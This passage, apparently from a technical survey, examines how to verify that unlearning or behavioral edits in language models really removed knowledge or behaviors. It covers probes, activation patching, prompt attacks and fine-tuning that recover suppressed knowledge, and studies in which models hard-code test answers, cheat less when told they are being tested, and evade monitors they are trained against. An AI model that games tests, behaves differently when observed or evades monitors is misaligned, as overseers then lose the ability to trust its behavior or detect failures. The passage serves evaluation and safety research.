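POUR-P, a method designed to change activations, had nearly the opposite results. The probe reached 83.4 percent on it, the highest of the seven unlearned networks and 38 points above the retain model. But it was also one of the two networks closest to the retain models, with a centered kernel alignment of 0.63. A developer's choice between SCRUB and POUR-P would therefore depend on which test they used.

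The probe tests whether a linear classifier can pick out the forgotten class, while the similarity measure covers the whole arrangement of activations, including features unrelated to that class. A network can therefore differ from every retain model because unlearning damaged it. UNSIR, another method in the study, scored 0.02 for similarity, but it also classified only 28 percent of the remaining images correctly. SCRUB kept 99 percent accuracy on the remaining classes, so obvious damage doesn't explain its result, but the similarity score alone doesn't show that the network still holds information about the forgotten class.

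Yong and colleagues treat a network outside the range as inconsistent with retraining on that measure, but they don't conclude that a network inside it is free of problems. The same caution applies to a probe score that matches the retain model's. The paper reports only one retain-model score for the probe, so it isn't clear whether SCRUB's 0.9-point difference is within normal variation. Running the probe on all ten retain models would have shown whether it is.

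Training a retain model for a language model sometimes takes little compute. TOFU uses fictional authors, and the original model learned about them through fine-tuning, so a developer can fine-tune the same starting model again without the authors in the forget set. Reisizadeh and colleagues used a model with 1 billion parameters for TOFU, which is small enough for several such runs. For WMDP, a developer would have to filter the biology texts out of the original training data and train a new model from scratch, which few can afford.

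A partial substitute for a retain model is to invent new facts in the same style as the forget set and never train the model on them. The developer fits a generative probe to some of the questions about these facts and tests it on the rest, using the same sample sizes as in the real test. The model's activations can't contain the invented answers, so any success must come from the wording of the questions or patterns in the answers. A probe on a real retain model would probably score higher, because that model could also infer some of the true answers from related material left in its training data.

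## Checking a removal through an unedited model, outputs and relearning

Probe results on unlearned models depend on the kind of probe, its training data and the baseline. Developers can also check a removal without training a probe on the edited model. They can pass the edited model's activations to the original model, examine what the edited model writes, or train it a little further to see whether the removed ability returns.

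### Patching activations into the original model

Activation patching replaces some of a model's activations with those from another run and measures how the output changes. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) uses this to test unlearning. Its Unlearning Depth Score runs from 0, for intact knowledge, to 1, for knowledge erased to the level of a retain model. Computing the score requires a retain model, the unlearned model and the full model, which is the model before unlearning.

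Suppose a question asks what genre an invented author writes in, and the answer is "historical fiction". The researchers give all the models the question together with the right answer, so that they process identical text. They then run the full model again, but at one layer they replace its activations at the positions where it predicts the words of the answer. The later layers of the full model continue from the replacements. The researchers measure how much less likely the right answer becomes:

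D = average over the answer's tokens of (log p before replacement − log p after)

In Stage 1, the replacements come from the retain model. A large drop at a layer means the full model has information about the answer there that the retain model lacks. Early layers often show almost no drop, because the full model can still get the answer from its own activations at other positions. The researchers keep only the layers where the drop exceeds 0.05.

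In Stage 2, the replacements come from the unlearned model. The erasure ratio at each layer is

ratio = D with the unlearned model's activations / D with the retain model's activations

with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 as 1. If unlearning worked, the unlearned model's activations should hurt the prediction as much as the retain model's do, and the ratio is 1. If the knowledge is intact, they do no harm and the ratio is 0. The score for a question is the average ratio across layers, weighted by the Stage 1 drop, and the model's score is the average over questions.

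### A case where a fixed decoder gives the wrong answer

Lee, Kim and Jo compared patching with a simpler method called the logit lens, which applies the model's final decoder directly to the activations of an earlier layer. They used the "historical fiction" question and a model that had learned to prefer answers such as "I don't know".

| Layer | Drop, retain model's activations | Drop, unlearned model's activations | Erasure ratio from patching | Erasure ratio from the fixed decoder |
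| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 0.053 | −0.059 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.346 | 0.039 | 0.113 | 1 |
| 11 | 0.838 | 0.088 | 0.105 | 1 |
| 13 | 1.299 | 0.299 | 0.230 | 1 |
| 15 | 1.713 | 0.436 | 0.254 | 0.254 |

At layer 13, the retain model's activations divide the typical probability of each answer token by e^1.299, or about 3.7. The unlearned model's activations divide it by only 1.3. For the five layers in the table, the weighted average is the sum of the unlearned drops, with the negative one counted as 0, divided by the sum of the retain drops:

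0.862 / 4.249 ≈ 0.20

With the remaining layers included, patching gives 0.209, so most of the knowledge survived. The fixed decoder gives 0.801, above the 0.77 threshold that the researchers suggest for calling a model erased on their own score.

Their explanation is that unlearning had rotated or distorted the activations so that the decoder could no longer read them, but the remaining layers of the full model could still turn them into the right answer. The two methods agree at layer 15, the last layer, because only the decoder comes after it.

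### How far to trust the score

The researchers compared 20 metrics, mostly with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and the TOFU questions about invented authors. They first tested how well each metric separated 30 models trained with the forget set from 30 trained without it. The Unlearning Depth Score had an AUROC of 0.971, compared with 0.947 for the best metric based on outputs, 0.927 for the fixed decoder and 0.648 for centered kernel alignment. None of these 60 models had gone through unlearning, so the test doesn't show whether the score can detect knowledge that unlearning has disguised. The threshold of 0.77 comes from the same 60 models.

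They then tested how stable the metrics were on 150 unlearned models, made with eight methods. They compressed each model's weights to 4 bits and, separately, retrained each model for one pass through the forget set. A metric did well if compression barely changed its value and if the models it classed as erased responded to retraining as the retain model did. The Unlearning Depth Score again came first, at 0.932 out of 1, ahead of the fixed decoder at 0.879.

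A model's average score can hide large differences between types of question. One model trained to answer "I don't know" scored 0.624 on 21 yes-or-no questions but below 0.05 on every other type, including names and book titles.

The evidence comes from one benchmark with short factual answers, although the researchers also checked the score's basic behavior on models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. The method also needs a retain model. Without one, a developer can run Stage 2 alone, which ranked the 150 models almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.994) but gives no scale for judging a single model. Because the ratio is capped at 1, a badly damaged model can get the same score as a perfectly unlearned one.

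RMU could get a high score for the same reason it passed the linear probe test. Its scrambled activations would hurt the full model's predictions, even if later layers of the unlearned model still stored the knowledge.

Lee, Kim and Jo also propose using the score to choose training settings. When they included it in the selection, the best learning rate for negative preference optimization rose from 0.00002 to 0.00005, and the method's score rose by 0.199. This may well produce better unlearning, but the score has then been used to make the edit, so the developer needs another test to confirm the removal. They also suggest that the score is stable enough for developers to skip retesting after compression and relearning. A developer who followed both suggestions would skip a relearning test when it was most needed.

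### Two uses of an unedited model

Patching takes activations from the edited model, so it can detect knowledge that the model never writes down. In the lie-detector and feature-reward experiments, a frozen copy rereads the edited model's text and computes its own activations from it, which makes the check closer to an output test. If the sales assistant avoids a question about a defect, the frozen copy can respond to the evasive reply but can't access what the assistant computed while writing it.

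Unlike rereading, patching can fail because of representation drift. In Case 1 of the earlier two-number example, the edit moved the signal for lying from a to b, but the original model lies only when a is 1. If a developer patched the edited activations (0, 1) into the original model, it would answer honestly, and the edit would appear to have worked. Reading the edited model's own answers would show that it still lied.

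### Varying the prompts and the scoring

An output test works regardless of how the model encodes a behavior, but its result depends on the prompts and how the developer scores the answers. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tested eight unlearning methods on WMDP's multiple-choice biology questions. They scored the letter the model wrote and, separately, the letter it gave the highest probability. If the written answer wasn't one of the four letters, they gave it 25 percent, the score for guessing.

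Zephyr-7B answered 66.5 percent correctly before unlearning and about 30 percent after RMU. But only 40 percent of the RMU model's answers were in the right format, and those were about 40 percent accurate. The overall score therefore mixes two groups:

0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 25% = 31%

The questions the model answered properly may have been easier, so this doesn't prove that it knew 40 percent of the rest. Across methods, the written answers and the probabilities gave similar results, and the researchers concluded that the answer format was generally not masking the models' knowledge.

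They also rewrote the questions as conversations and poems, translated them, replaced technical terms with variables, and put irrelevant text in front of them. Putting Hindi filler text before the question raised accuracy to 57.3 percent for a model treated with ELM (erasure of language memory), another unlearning method. That restored (57.3 − 25)/(66.5 − 25), or 78 percent, of the original advantage over guessing. The filler also let linear probes find the answers, so the choice of prompts can change a probe's result too. No other unlearning method showed a comparable recovery.

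Some of those methods, including gradient difference and representation noising, also reduced the model's general ability, so their resistance may partly reflect damage to the model. RMU preserved general ability and resisted both the rewritten prompts and the probes. Later tests showed that fine-tuning can still bring back much of the knowledge it targeted.

Multiple-choice questions can also overstate what a model knows. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always picking the longest option answers 46 percent of WMDP's biology questions correctly. They removed questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version that doesn't show the model the options and compares the probabilities it gives to each answer separately.

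Changing the setting matters as much as changing the wording. For the sales assistant, a developer could replace the bonus with other pressures, such as a customer about to leave, and replace single questions with long conversations or tasks that use tools. Sampling many answers to the same prompt finds rare failures. If a prompt produces a lie 2 percent of the time, the chance of at least one lie in 64 answers is 1 − 0.98⁶⁴, or about 73 percent.

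### What zero failures show

Suppose the developer runs n independent trials, each with the same probability p of failure, and finds none. The chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting it to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that is compatible with the result at 95 percent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The limit for 300 trials is just under 1 percent. A model at that limit would fail almost 10,000 times in a million uses. Lowering the limit to 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 trials without a failure.

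The trials must also be independent draws from the situations the developer cares about. Three hundred answers to a single prompt are weak evidence about other prompts. If the developer takes ten answers to each of 30 prompts, and the prompt alone determines whether the model fails, there are effectively only 30 trials and the limit rises to 9.5 percent. Scoring mistakes can also raise the limit. If the judge misses half of all failures, 300 clean results are compatible with a true failure rate of about 2 percent.

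None of this covers a deliberate search for a failure. Someone trying to misuse the model can choose the prompts, and a prompt that produces the behavior every time may almost never appear in ordinary use. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, point out that the worst behavior found with prompts is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do. Nobody can try every prompt, since there are vastly more possible strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe.

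### Models that recognize tests

A model can pass an output test because it recognizes the test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a researcher put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat, and it cheated in 34 percent of runs. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark for agent behavior cut this to 7 percent. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent with it. The researcher calls the results very tentative.

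Those figures show how test recognition can distort a comparison between two versions. Without the line, the newer model cheated 23 percentage points less often than the older one. With the line, the difference was 46 points, so telling the models they were being tested would have doubled the apparent improvement.

Models can also do worse in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared safety tests with similar situations in real use at OpenAI, and all six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test had no significant effect. Giving it a purpose for the test changed its success rate substantially, in one direction if the purpose was correct and in the opposite direction if it was incorrect.

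It is easier to detect that a model recognizes a test than to estimate how that recognition changes its behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) says that Anthropic linked signs of test awareness inside Claude Mythos 5.2 to a concrete choice in 43 percent of its audit transcripts. It criticizes the company for giving little indication of how large the effect was, or whether it made the model look better or worse. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) says that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of such behavioral evaluations.

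A developer can estimate the effect of test recognition by running the original and edited models with and without telling them they are being tested. If the edited model's advantage shrinks when the models aren't told, some of the improvement depends on recognizing the test. This comparison won't detect a model that recognizes the test either way. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* therefore starts from real conversations, with identifying details removed, and has a new model continue them. These conversations should look more like ordinary use than invented test prompts do, but they may contain few of the rare situations in which a removed behavior would return.

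### Why people may ask for behavioral evidence

Developers may need to convince someone else that an edit failed, such as an executive who would have to withdraw a product. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that evidence from a model's internals alone probably won't persuade people to take costly action. Even if a method had strong theoretical and experimental support, they would be reluctant to act on a suspicious reading from a deception probe when the behavior itself looked harmless. According to the essay, they would probably want to see bad behavior that people can understand.

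Internal methods can help find that behavior, for example by identifying a prompt on which the model does something plainly harmful. They can also support one explanation of a bad action over another, or lead engineers to take precautions that require little effort. But a developer who optimizes the prompt enough might make any model look bad, so the search must be limited. One reader of the essay took it as a challenge to interpretability researchers to explain their evidence better.

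A model's behavior is more useful for showing that a removal failed than that it succeeded. One clear lie on an ordinary prompt shows that the edit failed, but a model could give a thousand honest answers and still be able to lie.

### Retraining on some facts to recover others

Relearning tests train the edited model further to see what returns. The obvious test is to train it on the removed facts and measure how soon it can answer questions about them, but the model may be learning the answers from the new training. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) presents a test that avoids this problem.

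They wanted to know whether information was still in the weights. The World Health Organization began in 1948. If unlearning has fully removed this fact, the weights should be no different, apart from chance, than if the true year had been 1949 and the model had learned that instead. Nobody can check this directly for a large model, so they looked for hidden facts as follows:

1. Choose facts that the model knows and that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
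2. Unlearn all of them.
3. Split them at random into a training set, T, and a test set, V.
4. Retrain the unlearned model on T.
5. Test it on V.

Retraining on T can't teach the model the answers in V, so if it answers V correctly afterward, the facts were still in its weights and retraining undid whatever was suppressing them.

Deeb and Roger used 628 facts for T and 157 for V. They tested three unlearning methods, including RMU, mostly on Llama 3 8B, and unlearned the facts as plain text but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions. Their measure was

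recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model on V after retraining / accuracy of the original model on V after the same retraining

For facts learned in the original training, the recovery rate was at least 88 percent with every method, as long as unlearning had not seriously damaged other abilities. Unlearning had therefore hidden most of the information rather than removed it.

The test works only if retraining on T does little to improve accuracy on V for a model that never knew the facts. Deeb and Roger checked this with randomly generated names and birth years. A model that had never seen them reached at most 31.2 percent on V after retraining, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Part of the difference may be chance, since they took the best result from several training settings.

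As with probe scores, subtracting a never-trained model's score from both the original and unlearned models' scores gives a better measure of what remains. If the original model scores 80 percent after retraining, the unlearned model 70 percent and a never-trained model 31 percent, the recovery rate is 88 percent but the share remaining is 80 percent. A model that guessed at random would still have a recovery rate of 31 percent.

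When Deeb and Roger taught a model the random birthdays through fine-tuning and then unlearned them, the recovery rate was high for RMU but below 35 percent for the other two methods, which may have actually removed some of the facts. A method could therefore look better when tested on fine-tuned facts than on knowledge from the original training. TOFU's facts about invented authors are also taught through fine-tuning, so this caution applies to the Unlearning Depth Score and to the TOFU results for PARS.

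Failure to recover V doesn't prove removal, because if unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on T might not recover the facts in V. Deeb and Roger tested a version of this by training a model to hide some people's birthdays while still answering questions about others. Retraining raised its accuracy from 35 to 83 percent, but other ways of hiding facts might resist retraining better. Poorly chosen training settings can also make a model look secure. One method, designed to make fine-tuning harder, failed once they tried a wide range of learning rates and training lengths.

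Later relearning studies often report how much accuracy rises during retraining, which can mislead if the models start at different levels. A model that goes from 25 to 55 percent gains more than one that goes from 45 to 60 percent, but it ends with lower accuracy. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) handles this by comparing versions of two methods with nearly the same accuracy before retraining, and by reporting the accuracy afterward.

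### Tampering tests

Che and colleagues tested 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, most made with one of eight unlearning methods. They used five attacks that change the prompt and six that tamper with the model by perturbing its activations, deleting weights or fine-tuning it. The table gives accuracy on WMDP's biology questions for the best version from each of four methods. The original model scored 70 percent.

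| Method | After unlearning | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Circuit breakers | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

The last method was the most robust, but its models often did not write fluently. For the methods that kept the model useful, 16 or fewer steps of fine-tuning restored more than 30 percentage points. A single step restored more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

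The better of two kinds of fine-tuning also matched or beat the best of the five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models. It did as well on 60 of the 65 against separate attacks that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had kept from most of the team. Fine-tuning therefore gives a cautious estimate of what prompts could achieve, which makes a tampering test useful even for a model whose weights will stay private. However, the test can miss weaknesses to prompts, and all 65 models come from one original. *TamperBench* (2026) collects attacks, defenses and scoring rules in one toolkit, which makes it easier to run the same tests on other models.

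### Comparison with a model that never learned

Quick recovery is evidence of hidden knowledge only if a model without that knowledge would learn more slowly. O'Brien and colleagues provided this comparison by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data filtered to remove text about dangerous biology. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of such text. Earlier methods had failed within a few hundred steps.

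They also fine-tuned the models on WikiText, a collection of ordinary encyclopedia articles. The circuit-breaker models soon regained their biology scores, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. Since the same training didn't improve the filtered models' scores, the circuit-breaker models must have had the knowledge already.

The filtered models exposed a flaw in another test. An attack that perturbed activations raised their multiple-choice scores surprisingly far but did not work when the questions had no answer options. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the attack taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice questions. Without the filtered models for comparison, a developer would probably have mistaken those tricks for hidden knowledge.

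A model that lacks some knowledge can still use it when the prompt supplies it. The filtered models answered biology questions well when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Circuit breakers prevented this, but none of the defenses withstood fine-tuning combined with such a passage.

Slow relearning doesn't prove absence either, because training can make a subject hard to learn. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models from scratch on data with most medical documents removed. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They then counted how many tokens of medical text each model needed to match a model trained on unfiltered data at predicting text from PubMed, a database of biomedical research.

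| Model with about 1 billion parameters | Tokens needed |
| --- | --- |
| Filtering only | 0.10 million |
| Filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million |
| Filtering of individual medical tokens | 0.23 million |
| Filtering plus suppression during training | 2.09 million |

The suppressed model took about 20 times as much training as the one trained without the documents. Slower learning, like a probe score far below a retain model's, may be welcome if the aim is to make misuse harder, but a model that had never seen the documents would learn faster.

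The number of tokens needed for relearning also depends on what the researchers measure. Filtering withstood 300 million tokens of training in one study and 0.1 million in the other, partly because the studies filtered different subjects and amounts of data. Learning to predict medical prose is also probably easier than learning the facts needed to answer specialist questions. Relearning figures are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which test and baseline were used.

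### Distillation as a removal method

A model can almost perfectly match the outputs of a model that was never trained on a behavior and still relearn that behavior quickly. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's output probabilities on text in both languages, until an output test on such text could hardly have distinguished the two. Yet when they trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster.

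They also trained a new model, starting from random weights, to copy the same outputs, and it relearned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. They saw the same pattern in arithmetic, where the abilities to remove were multiplication and division. This kind of training, called distillation, does not transfer hidden abilities because the new model never receives the weights that stored them.

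This suggests a way to remove an ability without having a model that was never trained on it to copy. The developer applies an ordinary unlearning method, then distills the resulting model into a new one. In these experiments, the distilled models relearned the ability more slowly than the unlearned ones, and in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The result depended on how well the unlearning had worked. RMU produced a poor teacher for arithmetic, with 62 percent accuracy on the problems it was meant to still solve and 6.8 percent on those it was meant to fail, compared with 80 and 1.3 percent for the best method.

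Distillation into a new model costs nearly as much as training one. To reduce the cost, Lee, Foote and colleagues damaged the unlearned model's weights only partly before distilling:

new weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + αβ × random noise

Setting α to 0 leaves the model unchanged, and setting both α and β to 1 gives a completely random start. Between these extremes, more damage slowed relearning but took longer to repair. At its strongest, the method resisted relearning as well as retraining on perfectly filtered data did, with 60 to 80 percent of the computation. On WMDP with Gemma-2-2B, an existing open model, it slowed relearning but lowered general knowledge scores by 4.88 percent on average, and some other methods offered a trade-off at least as good. The researchers think this is because they distilled on too little text.

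*DUET* (2026) distills a model that is prompted to suppress Harry Potter answers. Adding an instruction to ignore that prompt raised the original model's score on the forgotten questions from 4.52 to 37.62, close to its normal 39.99. The distilled model, which suppresses the answers without being prompted to, rose only from 5.98 to 7.27. It therefore resists one kind of prompt, but the bilingual experiment is a reason to run a relearning test as well.

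### Adapting the test to behaviors

Deeb and Roger tested their method on facts and warn that it doesn't cover abilities such as coding, where practice on one problem helps with others. Behaviors such as deception pose the same difficulty, because training a model to lie about product defects could make it lie about its own mistakes, even if it had never done so before. A few examples can be enough to change a behavior. In earlier work cited by Che and colleagues, fine-tuning on ten examples undid GPT-3.5's refusals. A behavior's quick return after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that an edit had only hidden it.

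A developer could still divide the behavior by situation. For the sales assistant, T could contain lies about defects, while V tests whether the model conceals failed repairs or invents customer reviews, both of which the original model did. The developer would briefly train the edited model, the original and a control that never lied, such as a version from before the lying began, on T in the same way. If the edited model then lies in 40 percent of the V situations and the control in 38 percent, the training probably taught the lying. If the control lies in only 5 percent, the edited model had probably kept much of the original behavior.

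The developer should also retrain the edited model on harmless text that contains no deception, as O'Brien and colleagues did with encyclopedia articles. If the lying returns in the edited model but doesn't appear in the control, the edited model can't have learned it from the harmless text, so the edit had only suppressed it.

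## Keeping a detector out of training and checking that it still works

Output tests and relearning tests take too long to run on every reply that a deployed model writes. A probe or a language-model monitor takes less time, so a developer may keep one out of training and use it for the final check, as Kokotajlo recommends. But a detector left out of the loss still depends on the training, because it reads the model's text or activations, and training changes both.

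Suppose a developer penalizes the sales assistant whenever a language-model monitor flags a reply as dishonest, and uses a deception probe only after training. Even though the probe doesn't affect the reward, training could still change its scores. If the assistant learns to word its lies so that the monitor doesn't flag them, the new wording produces different activations, and the probe may score those lower too. Representation drift could also make the probe score the old wording incorrectly.

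Feedback spillover occurs when training on one signal changes what another signal measures. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026) cites an experiment in which training that scored only a model's output made the model's written reasoning less revealing, even on other tasks.

### Evasion, degradation and d′

Evasion means bad cases get lower scores after training, so a threshold chosen beforehand misses more of them. Degradation means bad and good cases become harder to tell apart at any threshold. Either can happen without the other.

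AUROC measures degradation but not evasion, since it doesn't change when all scores fall by the same amount. The same is true of d′ ("d prime"), a measure from signal detection theory:

d′ = (mean score of bad cases − mean score of good cases) / σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores within each group. If both groups follow normal curves with the same σ, the gap between a random bad score and a random good one averages d′ in units of σ, with a standard deviation of √2. AUROC is the chance that this gap is above zero:

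AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. A d′ of 0 gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a d′ of 1 gives 0.76. Near the top of the scale, d′ shows changes that AUROC compresses, since values of 3 and 4 correspond to 0.983 and 0.998.

In the table, a made-up deception probe has σ = 2, and the developer set its threshold at 5 before training.

| After training | Mean, honest replies | Mean, lies | d′ | Lies caught | Honest replies flagged |
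| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 2 | 8 | 3 | 93% | 7% |
| Evasion only | −2 | 4 | 3 | 31% | under 0.1% |
| Degradation only | 6 | 8 | 1 | 93% | 69% |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 0 | 7% | 7% |

With evasion only, lowering the threshold to 1 restores the original rates of 93 percent of lies caught and 7 percent false alarms. With degradation only, no threshold restores both rates. Raising it to 9 cuts false alarms to 7 percent, but the probe then catches only 31 percent of lies. Evasion is more likely to mislead a developer who keeps the old threshold, because the probe rarely fires, as it would after a successful edit. The many false alarms in the third row would at least prompt the developer to investigate.

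### Training against one of six detectors

Aether Research, an AI safety group, measured both effects in July 2026. Its researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on programming problems where the reward depended only on passing a visible test. The model could pass by writing the expected answer into its code instead of solving the problem. Models that stayed honest passed about 60 percent of the time at most, so hard-coding paid better unless a detector penalized it. The reward was

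R = R_task − λP

where R_task is 1 for passing the test and 0 otherwise, and P is the detector's suspicion on a scale from 0 to 1. With λ at 1, the most common setting, a hack that the detector finds completely suspicious earns nothing. The researchers also tried a λ of 0.5 to encourage hacking, which leaves the same hack with 0.5, close to what an honest model could earn.

The researchers used six detectors. Four were language-model monitors. A weaker model (Claude Haiku 3, AUROC 0.9 on example hacks) and a stronger one (DeepSeek-chat, 0.99) were each used in two versions, one that saw only the output and one that also saw the written reasoning. The other two detectors were linear probes, one for deception in general and one for reward hacking on these particular problems. The researchers trained against one detector at a time and tracked the others.

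The probes run on a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the text, so only a change in what the trained model wrote, not representation drift, can change their results.

Most detectors got slightly worse even in the control runs, which had no monitor in the reward. The researchers put this down to the model hacking more and producing different text from before. They subtracted this decline from the other results, and three patterns remained:

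- Training against a probe made all the language-model monitors considerably worse at separating hacks from honest answers, perhaps even more than it harmed the other probe.
- Training against a weak monitor made the probes worse.
- Training against a strong monitor made most of the other detectors better.

Evasion followed a somewhat different pattern. When the model learned to evade a weak monitor, it also evaded the other version of that monitor fairly well and lowered the probes' suspicion scores a little. Training against a probe lowered the language-model monitors' scores less often. The model rarely evaded the strong monitor. When that monitor's suspicion scores for hacks did drop, the weak monitor's dropped at least as much. These drops were small, typically from 1.0 to 0.9, so they are weak evidence that a model able to evade the strong monitor completely would evade all six.

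In one run, the researchers trained the model against the weak monitor that saw its reasoning. A strong held-out monitor with the same access then became much worse at telling hacks from honest answers. Its d′ fell from 3.75 to 1.25, and its AUROC from 0.996 to 0.810. Before training, it rated an honest answer as more suspicious than a hack in about one random pair in 250, and afterward in about one in five. The hacks had not evaded the monitor, which still rated them as suspicious, but it had started to rate correct code as suspicious too, probably because the model now wrote about both in a similar way. The weak monitors and the probes ended with a d′ of about 0, and the probes gave high scores to everything.

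These results come from one model in one environment, with a few dozen runs and wide error bars, so the individual effects may not replicate. The researchers warn against trusting any single correlation, and they can't explain why some detectors degraded less when trained against than when held out. They also couldn't have predicted whether training against a probe would help or harm the monitors. This unpredictability is probably the most useful result for a developer, because it means that a claim of independence needs its own evidence.

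### Probes that read the edited model

If a held-out probe reads the edited model's activations instead of a frozen copy's, the developer has to account for changes in the activations as well as in the text.

Training a model against a probe at one layer can also degrade held-out probes at other layers. Fel and colleagues trained models against a probe at layer 19 and found that original probes got worse from about layer 6 onward, because the gradient from the probe passes back through the earlier layers and changes them. In a single run on Mistral, an open model, the original probe at layer 19 had an AUROC of 0.30 after 400 updates, which means that it usually ranked safe answers above harmful ones. Fresh linear probes, trained on the updated model, reached 0.83 to 0.87 across the layers.

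Ordinary fine-tuning can have a milder version of the same effect. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open models, updated the models without using the probes' scores, and then retested the same probes. After fine-tuning, AUROC had dropped by at least 0.05 in 43 to 54 percent of cases, depending on the kind of fine-tuning, and was below 0.70 in about one case in seven. Compressing the weights caused a drop of at least 0.05 in only 2 percent of cases. Across all updates, drops of this size were most common for probes that detect private information (57 percent of cases) and least common for probes that detect whether a model should refuse (8 percent). In a sample of 42 cases, retraining the probe typically recovered 98 percent of the lost performance.

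Duan also repaired the old probes without new labels. Duan ran the same prompts through both models and used the paired activations to fit a map from the new model's activations back to the old model's, so that the original probe could be applied to the result. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, although a repair only had to recover half of the lost AUROC or raise the AUROC above 0.70.

The repair suits everyday monitoring better than checking a removal, because the developer fits the map to reproduce the activations from before the edit, when the behavior was still there. In Case 3 of the two-number example, the edit had removed the signal a, but b still varied with the length of the prompt, at 0.9 on bonus prompts and 0.2 on the others. A map that subtracts 0.2 from b and divides by 0.7 recovers the old values of a exactly. The original probe would then detect a lying signal that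 the edit had removed and the map had rebuilt from prompt length.

Fresh probes may still work even after the kind of training that Nanda worries about most. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes training against probes that the researchers kept updating as the model changed, with gradients passing through the probes. The models quickly evaded frozen probes and kept the unwanted behavior. With updated probes, two models gave fewer harmful answers and a third became more honest under pressure. Fresh probes trained afterward had AUROCs comparable to those of probes on the original models. The training also penalized changes to the model's answers on ordinary requests, which may have helped. The fresh probes resembled the ones used in training, so the results don't show whether a different kind of held-out detector would still have worked.

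Together with Fel and colleagues' result, this suggests that a developer should hold out labeled examples and train a new probe on them at the end, instead of relying on a probe trained before the edit. The new probe still needs the controls and baselines described earlier.

### Testing the detector on known cases

If a held-out detector raises no alarms on the edited model, this is evidence that the behavior is gone only if the detector would have raised an alarm had the behavior occurred. Developers can test this by running the detector on cases where they already know whether the behavior occurred.

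*Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) tests whether monitors still work after being used in training. The researchers ran 553 labeled responses, 278 of which contained reward hacks, through models trained with a monitor. When the monitor had only affected the reward, a linear probe and another activation monitor still flagged nearly all the hacks, with few false alarms. When the monitor's score had been part of the loss, the monitor used in each run flagged none of the responses after 720 steps. This happened in all three runs with each of the four kinds of monitor.

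The contrast fits the earlier distinction between gradients and scalar rewards. But Wong and colleagues also found drift with an ordinary reward penalty, so a developer should test the detector on the known cases with either method.

Replaying old text tests only whether the detector can still read the activations. The edited model may also have learned to misbehave in new ways, as in Wong and colleagues' biography task, where the probe missed most of the hacks that emerged during training. The developer therefore needs examples of misbehavior written by the edited model and labeled by people, unit tests or another source that doesn't depend on the detector. If the edited model still lies in 2 percent of its replies, the developer would have to label about 2,500 replies to find 50 lies. If the detector catches 45 of the 50, its detection rate is 90 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval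 of roughly 78 to 97 percent.

After a successful edit, the model may no longer tell such lies. The developer could then instruct the model to lie, or collect lies from versions saved earlier in the same training run, but neither is a perfect substitute. Zhou and Tao cite evidence that monitors trained on hacks written on request may miss the hacks that reinforcement learning produces.

The test should also use the detector exactly as it will run in practice. Zhou and Tao chose a probe that had an AUROC of 0.775 when it read the activations at the end of the model's code. During training, their software instead applied the probe after an added exchange in which the model said it had answered truthfully. At that point in the text, the probe's score was practically zero from the first recorded step, whatever the model had done. All three models trained with this probe hacked in at least 95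 percent of their answers, about as often as a model trained without a monitor. Running a few known hacks through the training setup would have exposed the mistake before training began.

The developer can use the same labeled cases to recalibrate the threshold. For a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the developer scores 1,000 honest replies from the edited model and sets the threshold so that 50 exceed it. The developer then uses a separate set of honest replies and lies to measure the detection and false-alarm rates to report. Recalibration may often help, because evasion seemed to affect Aether's held-out detectors more than degradation did, though Aether's researchers were unsure how much weight to give this. If d′ has fallen sharply, the developer needs another detector.

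### When to check

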